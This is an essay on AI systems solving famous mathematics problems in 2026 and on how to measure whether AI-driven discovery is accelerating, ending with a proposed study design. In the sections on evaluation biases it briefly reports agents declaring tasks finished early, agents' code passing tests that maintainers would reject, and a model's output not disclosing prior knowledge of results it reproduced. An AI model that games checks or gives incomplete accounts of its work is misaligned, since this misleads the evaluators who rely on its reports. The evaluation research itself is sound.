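The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move the points of a space. It stated that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can undo the move. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that he thanked a friend for asking about the problem.

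In September, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The system proved that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time.

OpenAI's October release included faster ways to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and to multiply very large whole numbers. Both had taken about n log n steps for an input of size n, and the new methods needed very slightly fewer. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new power of log n for the Fourier transform as 0.9999999999999 instead of 1. Even for a billion billion numbers, that change alone would save less than one step in a trillion. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), Andreas Maier reports that on November 24 OpenAI found the fewest steps the transform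 can take in the standard model, about n times the square root of log n. For the same billion billion numbers, that is about eight steps per number instead of 60, leaving aside constant factors. vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of the year's new algorithms "galactic" because their constant factors are too large for them to help at any practical size.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line. Alpöge released a proof on November 20. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. The formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. One, the determinant, is quick to compute with additions and multiplications, but the new proofs show that the number of steps needed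 for the other, the permanent, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

#### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Human contributions to these results varied widely. An internal version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026).

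Alpöge did much more on the Riemann hypothesis, which he had planned to work on someday since he was a student. In the note he released with the proof, he explains that he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. He released the proof only as Lean code, because an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could read.

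The work took about six weeks. His timeline begins on October 6 with a determinant argument that OpenAI announced that day, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One company's AI result therefore helped bring a much harder problem within reach of another company's model. As in the speedrun, picking one apple made another easier to reach. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out this effect.

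Tao also complained that AI models could not make partial progress on a problem and then build on it. Over the six weeks, Alpöge and Claude built on one partial result after another until they had a proof. This partly answers his complaint, although it may have been Alpöge, rather than Claude, who preserved the progress between steps.

### The earlier Riemann result

In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quoted Anthropic's account of a different result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. While trying, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

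That was a real advance, but even a proof for 99% of the zeros would not prove the hypothesis, because a single exception would make it false. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before finding one that worked, and wrote 31 million tokens in all, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. People mostly offered encouragement, and told the model to "believe in itself", according to TechSpot. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

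The failed attempt in August and the successful one in November differed in more than the model used. In August the model worked for someone who left all the mathematical choices to it, while in November it worked with a number theorist who had prepared for this problem for years. The November model could also build on OpenAI's October results. Any of these differences might explain the success as well as an increase in the model's reach would.

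### Five measures of height

If these problems were low apples after all, the apple-picking comparison still holds. We need measures of difficulty that don't depend on who solved the problems, so that we don't call them low just because AI solved them.

| Problem | Years open | Lines of Lean | Standing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 80 | 1.2 million | Bloom's top ten Erdős problems |
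| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | – | Smale's list |
| Navier–Stokes | About 90 | – | Smale's list, $1 million prize |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | 17 million, later 76,000 | Smale's list, $1 million prize |
| VP ≠ VNP | 47 | 73,000 and 440,000 | Long seen as a step towards P ≠ NP |

#### Years and effort

Age is an imperfect measure of a problem's difficulty, because it counts the years when nobody was working on the problem as well as the years when many people were. By age, VP ≠ VNP was the easiest of the five, but Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the most important result of the year in his field, "which says a lot for 2026".

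Expert effort would be a better measure, but nobody has recorded the hours. The careers of individual mathematicians are the closest thing to a record. Aaronson writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. OpenAI's October release contained a proof of the conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

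#### Length and computing cost

Proof length is a less objective measure of difficulty than it looks, because it depends heavily on who writes the proof. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 1/200 as long, with 76,000 lines. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 440,000 lines to prove VP ≠ VNP and Anthropic used 73,000. If difficulty were proportional to line count, the Riemann hypothesis would be about as hard as VP ≠ VNP, and the unit distance conjecture would be 16 times as hard as VP ≠ VNP.

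Much of the length comes from background that Lean's library lacks. Claude took 13 million lines to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, more than five times the size of the library, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the software Claude used. That proof, known since 1995, fills 129 pages. The number of lines of Lean is therefore a poor measure of how hard a proof was to find. A counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to check. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning.

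The amount of computing used comes closest to height in the apple-picking model, because it measures what an agent needs to succeed. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If they all worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. If the Unique Games proof took anything like the October release's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a model needed very little computing to solve a problem that had occupied an expert for much of a career.

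The cost of solving a problem also depends on the model, and a later model might solve Navier–Stokes at a much lower cost. Cost can therefore be used to rank problems for one model, but not as a scale for comparing several models.

#### What experts expected

Rankings made before a problem is solved, such as Bloom's top ten, are the measure of difficulty least open to hindsight. Prizes are also set in advance. Erdős offered $300 for the unit distance problem in 1982 and raised the prize to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian magazine. The Riemann prize is $1 million, but Erdős was offering his own money.

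Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before it appeared they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their numbers, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

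By this measure the Riemann hypothesis ranked very high, and so did a lesser-known problem about multiplying tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables grows as n to some power, and mathematicians had been lowering the best known power since 1969. Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop 50 times as large. In November, OpenAI proved that the power can go no lower. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving the power is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

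METR had checked the same record in August and found no acceleration. An updated version of its chart will now show the largest drop in decades, followed by a permanently flat line. It will stay flat however capable later models are, because the problem is finished.

One weakness of forecasts is that they change with the news. After the November results, the chance that prediction markets gave of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% within a week, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Fortnow judged the problem much harder, writing that it remains "far out of reach for man or machine" because the VP ≠ VNP proof gives no technique for ordinary computation.

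The order of the five problems depends on how difficulty is measured, but none of the better measures suggests that they were easy. A proof may be long because it was written in Lean, and a $500 prize for a problem may reflect a mathematician's salary rather than its difficulty. Much stronger evidence of difficulty comes from Bloom's ranking, the Clay Institute's choice of problems and forecasts that were off by a decade or more.

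### Is the human still the tortoise?

The apple-picking model predicts that people do better than agents once the budget is large enough. People had by far the larger budget on these problems. Even ten mathematicians working full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 would have spent a combined 1,670 years on it. An agent still solved it first, with help from a mathematician.

This doesn't show that people could never have found the proof. If they had a 1% chance of success each year, the hypothesis would still have gone unproved for 167 years about one time in five. The list of famous open problems also includes only those that people happened not to solve. Fermat's Last Theorem would still be on the list if Andrew Wiles had not proved it in the 1990s.

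Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 940 pages long, without help from AI. He had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. By his own account, it still has many problems. If he can repair it, people were close to proving the hypothesis by themselves, and AI was only slightly ahead of them.

But the tortoise-and-hare pattern is a claim about totals, so the count over a whole list matters more than one close finish. Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems, which was not chosen to favor AI, includes the Jacobian conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. People had settled four of the 18 in 28 years, or one every seven years. AI settled three in four months, one of them with a great deal of human guidance. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in the first 11 months of 2026 would be about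 1 in 3,000.

If people do overtake agents on problems like these, it will evidently take larger budgets than mathematics has ever had. The simplest way to fix the model is to assume, as in the earlier example, that agents and people each have some apples that only they can pick.

#### Problems that suit a machine

One could reply that these problems were hard for people but easy for a machine, which is plausible for the two counterexamples. According to a column from the Mathematical Association of America, the model succeeded on unit distances because it assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known methods until one worked. Few people would spend years trying to refute a conjecture they believe. Will Sawin of Princeton then improved on the model's result by showing that ε can be larger than 0.014.

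The reply works less well for November. Mathematicians widely believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a willingness to doubt it was no advantage. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize it partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Fortnow describes a proof of VP ≠ VNP that splits the problem into two cases and handles one with a technique he surveyed in 2000. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the result went far beyond earlier methods. Fortnow and Gur may both be right, since a new combination of old methods can achieve something none of them could alone.

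Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, writes that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerous capability, he adds, more often than any other challenge.

However, a computer can check all of these results, which may be why they suit AI. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the November proofs are strong evidence against a low ceiling in mathematics but weak evidence about work that is harder to check.

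#### The failures nobody announces

Looking only at famous successes also leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI's October model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and at least one public attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed before the successful one. Up to 11 problems on Smale's list remain unsolved, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those their models have tried.

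Unannounced failures matter less for measuring reach than for measuring success rates, because one proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough to show that a model and a mathematician together can solve a problem that hard. A thousand failures on other problems wouldn't change that, but they would show that many problems are still out of reach or very expensive to solve.

### Solving and understanding

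In September, before the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao and the other Fields medallists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving a famous problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They objected to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks, which they thought was harming mathematics.

The gains of late 2026 are much smaller so far if understanding is what counts. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of its proofs had been understood by anyone yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She still thought there might be a more natural proof. Williams reports that the Riemann proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for.

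The gap may close quickly. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow soon, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo drafted a 265-page guide to the proof within two days. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, so people and agents are already working together to understand the proof.

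## Why the pattern has not been measured, and what would measure it

Nobody has yet given several generations of agents and a group of people the same problems and the same budgets, and published every attempt. McFadyen and colleagues came closest, but they tested no people. Most of the other evidence comes from contests, public records and company announcements, which served other purposes. Some of its biases exaggerate the newest models' gains, and others understate them.

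### Biases that inflate the latest gains

Spending tends to rise with each generation. In a July 2026 survey of metrics for METR, Cunningham quotes a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance requires more and more money. A bigger budget can raise a new model's score even if the model is no better than the old one. For example, three upgrades might add 20, ten and five points on equal budgets. If evaluators also raise the budget tenfold each time, and that alone adds ten points, they will record gains of 30, 20 and 15. The recorded gains shrink by only a third and then a quarter, even though the true gains halve each time.

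A tight token limit has the opposite effect, as it would have had on Zero Energy. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one of its measures because, without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

Unreported failures inflate the newest model's apparent gain if its owner tried it on more problems than earlier models. They can also hide diminishing returns, because readers see the successful runs but not the money spent on the failed ones.

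A new model can also get credit for gains that come from a new harness, and even a modest change to the harness can matter. When METR gave its speedrun agents four machines instead of one, along with tools for running experiments in parallel, the agents spent money on model computation about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments.

### Biases that hide them

If agents have already worked on a problem, a new model's gain on it looks too small. Starting from an older version of the problem avoids this but favours newer models, because their training data usually runs later and may include people's subsequent work on it. When METR started agents from the November 2024 speedrun record, GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to three later records, but its output didn't mention prior knowledge of them. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model's output to show what it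 has drawn from its training data.

Developers may also have trained a model on the test problem. Besides using up the easy gains, this can make the model do very well at first, so its early results overstate how much further spending would help. A model that learned five improvements in training can apply them within an hour, but then, like any other model, it has to search for more. Its progress would start fast and flatten, like the hare's, even if the returns to its searching never diminished. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on the speedrun.

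Secrecy probably makes recent gains look smaller too, and even a public model may perform below its ability. METR notes that Anthropic originally did not tell users when it limited Fable 5's help with developing language models. An outside tester could have measured a restricted model without knowing it.

In autumn 2026 METR got unusually good access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up research there. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against shrinking steps, but it describes progress per year, which more frequent releases could speed up even if each generation gained less.

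Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Why fields differ

METR offered four explanations for the uneven pace of discovery: spending, suitability for AI, secrecy and the quality of the records. Only suitability concerns agents' reach. Differences in the other three could produce the same gap between two fields even if agents had equal reach in both.

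Poor records are the explanation that fits the facts worst. They should make any acceleration look smaller, yet METR found acceleration in mathematics, where it considers the data hard to interpret. It found none in Stockfish, a free chess program, even though a third party tests every development version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. Secrecy doesn't explain the Stockfish result well either, because the developers publish their changes. Secrecy is a much better explanation for the methods that AI companies use to train their own models.

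Spending is harder to rule out. TTT-Discover's cheap records suggest there may be easy gains in fields where few people have looked. But many people have already worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, and METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarking on how many tokens had gone into it with "not much coming out of it yet". The obstacle on that problem, at least, seems to be difficulty rather than money.

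If optimization is harder for models because companies have trained them less on it, the next generation might catch up quickly. More training might help much less if it is harder because good ideas are rare and hard to recognize. Spending equal amounts on agents in each field would at least show whether money explains the gap. METR hoped to write a follow-up relating the four explanations to the apple-picking model, but none had appeared among its *Notes* by late November.

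### Work that is expensive to check

Speedruns, software flaws, simulated attacks and formal proofs all have answers that are fairly easy to check, unlike most science. As METR points out, other scientists usually judge research on its qualities, and the fields where progress can be expressed as a single number are generally those where results are easy to check. Time horizons had the same bias. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that a computer could score all the original tasks, which made them less open-ended and less dependent on judgment.

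Automatic checking helps in training agents, because developers can reward a model for each right answer. It also increases the return on extra spending, since an agent can try many times and keep whatever passes. Cunningham's survey for METR cites figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system, which solved almost no problems on its first try, more than 15% with 1,000 tries each, and more than 30% with a million. Another study he cites found that, without an automatic check, common ways of picking the best answer, such as a majority vote, improved little beyond several hundred tries. Returns within one generation should therefore diminish sooner on work that is hard to check.

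Passing a check also doesn't guarantee good work. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are founding a research organization that will test agents on long, messy work. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

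METR found something similar when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon chart in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

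These results are good evidence of a gap, but weak evidence that it is growing. A rejected paper counts as a failure even if it is far better than the one reviewers rejected last year. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to test at least two generations of models on both kinds of task and grade the open-ended work on a scale. If the gap is growing, anyone who judges a new generation by its gains in programming and mathematics will overestimate how much it improves at other tasks.

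Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour short tasks with low budgets, so they can miss what an agent would achieve with more time and money.

### How much data a decline needs

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, partly because of a shortage of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5. Even if the five-hour figure were exact, that interval would allow a gain of anywhere from about 20 minutes to 61 hours.

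Adding harder tasks helps, but METR (2026) notes that a change in the set of tasks slightly changes what the set measures. Researchers therefore have to rerun the old models on the new tasks before they can compare steps.

A long fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty, but it has to be longer than one might expect. Suppose the list has 200 problems, and three successive generations bring the total solved to 80, 110 and then 125. The number of newly solved problems fell by half between the second and third generations, from 30 to 15. The success rate on problems that were still unsolved fell by only about a third, from 25% (30 of 120) to 17% (15 of 90).

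The standard error of that difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 120 + 0.167 × 0.833 / 90) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. The rate fell by 8.3 points, about 1.5 standard errors. If both generations had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large in one direction or the other would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Bloom's list has 68 problems. With the same success rates, a test would need about 350 for an even chance of a statistically significant result (two standard errors), and about 700 for a four-in-five chance.

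Even these numbers hold only if the problems are independent. If the problems came in groups of four that were always solved or missed together, 200 problems would provide no more information than 50, and the difference would be only 0.75 standard errors. The comparison is also biased towards finding a decline, because the first two generations have already solved the problems that are easiest for models. The third could have improved as much as the second did and still have a lower success rate.

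Showing a convincing decline takes about five generations, even with a longer list. Three generations give two steps, and if step sizes vary at random between releases, the second step will be smaller than the first half the time, however precisely anyone measures them. Five generations give four steps, which would shrink in order by chance only one time in 24.

### Which metric to use

Cunningham's survey for METR describes many ways to summarize how scores rise with spending, and he generally avoids recommending any. For testing the three claims, these six are the most useful:

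| Metric | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Size of each step | The answer can change with the budget |
| Score where progress levels off | Reach | Some agents never level off |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score | Telling cheaper models from more capable ones | No figure if a model never gets there |
| Gain from each doubling of the budget | Fading returns | Hard to summarize if progress is irregular |
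| Expenditure horizon | Finding where people overtake agents | Unstable if the two curves have similar slopes, and no figure if agents always lead |
| Human cost of matching an agent's score | Size of each step in dollars | Requires good data on people |

An older model may have no cost figure for a score because it never achieved that score. If it failed even at $10,000 and a newer model succeeds for $100, the newer one probably has greater reach. If the older model succeeds for $1,000, the newer one may only be cheaper.

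The expenditure horizon is the natural way to test for the tortoise-and-hare pattern, but a poor way to compare generations. On the speedrun, assuming a lower price for human work reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Comparing how much it would cost people to match each agent's score is less sensitive to that price. Opus 4.8's speedup was about one and a half times GPT-5.5's, so if every 1% of speedup costs people the same amount, matching Opus 4.8 costs about 50% more, whatever that amount is. The comparison is fair only if both agents had the same budget.

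### A study that would test the claims

Researchers would begin with about 700 new or unsolved problems and ask experts to rank them by difficulty before any agent tried them. Human working time alone wouldn't be enough to measure difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks barely got harder for AI as human time rose from two minutes to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was also an expert's estimate rather than a measurement.

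The researchers would keep the problems secret until the study was over, so that nobody could train on them. Every model would start from an identical copy of the problems, and old and new models would run at the same time, which would require companies to keep old models available and allow tests of unreleased ones. Each model would run both in a shared harness and in the one its developer recommends, to show how much of each gain came from the harness.

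Some of the problems should have no automatic check. Experts would grade the answers to these without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote each one.

At least five generations of models would then work with budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000, including the cost of experiments. Each budget needs its own run. Cunningham's survey explains that someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who has a day, so the first day of a long run is a poor substitute for a one-day run. Agents also need encouragement to use the whole budget. METR had to nudge its agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished before trying very hard.

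People would work on the same problems with the same budgets and no AI help. The researchers should assign people to problems at random and count failed attempts, which METR's time horizons leave out. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failures raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test for another bias, which might also affect the doubling time. If more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the newest models get too little credit for completing them.

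Such a study would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. To save money, the researchers could limit the $10,000 budget and all the human work to a random 100 of the 700 problems. Testing five models with one harness and one attempt at each budget would then cost at most about $10 million. Repeated attempts and the second harness would add to that. Epoch AI has already spent more than $220,000 on a single model's attempts at 68 problems.

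The researchers could also test the apple-picking model's prediction that an agent's advantage over people shrinks after earlier work by agents but not after earlier work by people. They would use problems where progress accumulates, such as making a program faster, and prepare three copies of each: one untouched, one improved by people and one improved by an older agent. If agents lost as much of their advantage on the human-improved copy as on the agent-improved one, the prediction would be wrong.

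Before the first run, the researchers would publish a list of every planned attempt and the unit in which they meant to measure gains, since the choice of unit can reverse the answer. These results would then count for or against each claim:

| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns fade faster for agents than for people | Agents lead at $100 and people lead at $10,000, because each doubling of the budget helps people more | Each doubling helps agents at least as much as people, up to the largest budget |
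| Reach rises between generations | Newer models repeatedly solve problems at $100 that older ones keep failing at $10,000 | Older models solve the same problems once they have more money |
| Each generation adds less than the last | Gains shrink over at least four steps, at every budget, by more than chance or a shortage of hard problems would explain | Gains stay level or grow, or shrink only under a tight spending limit |
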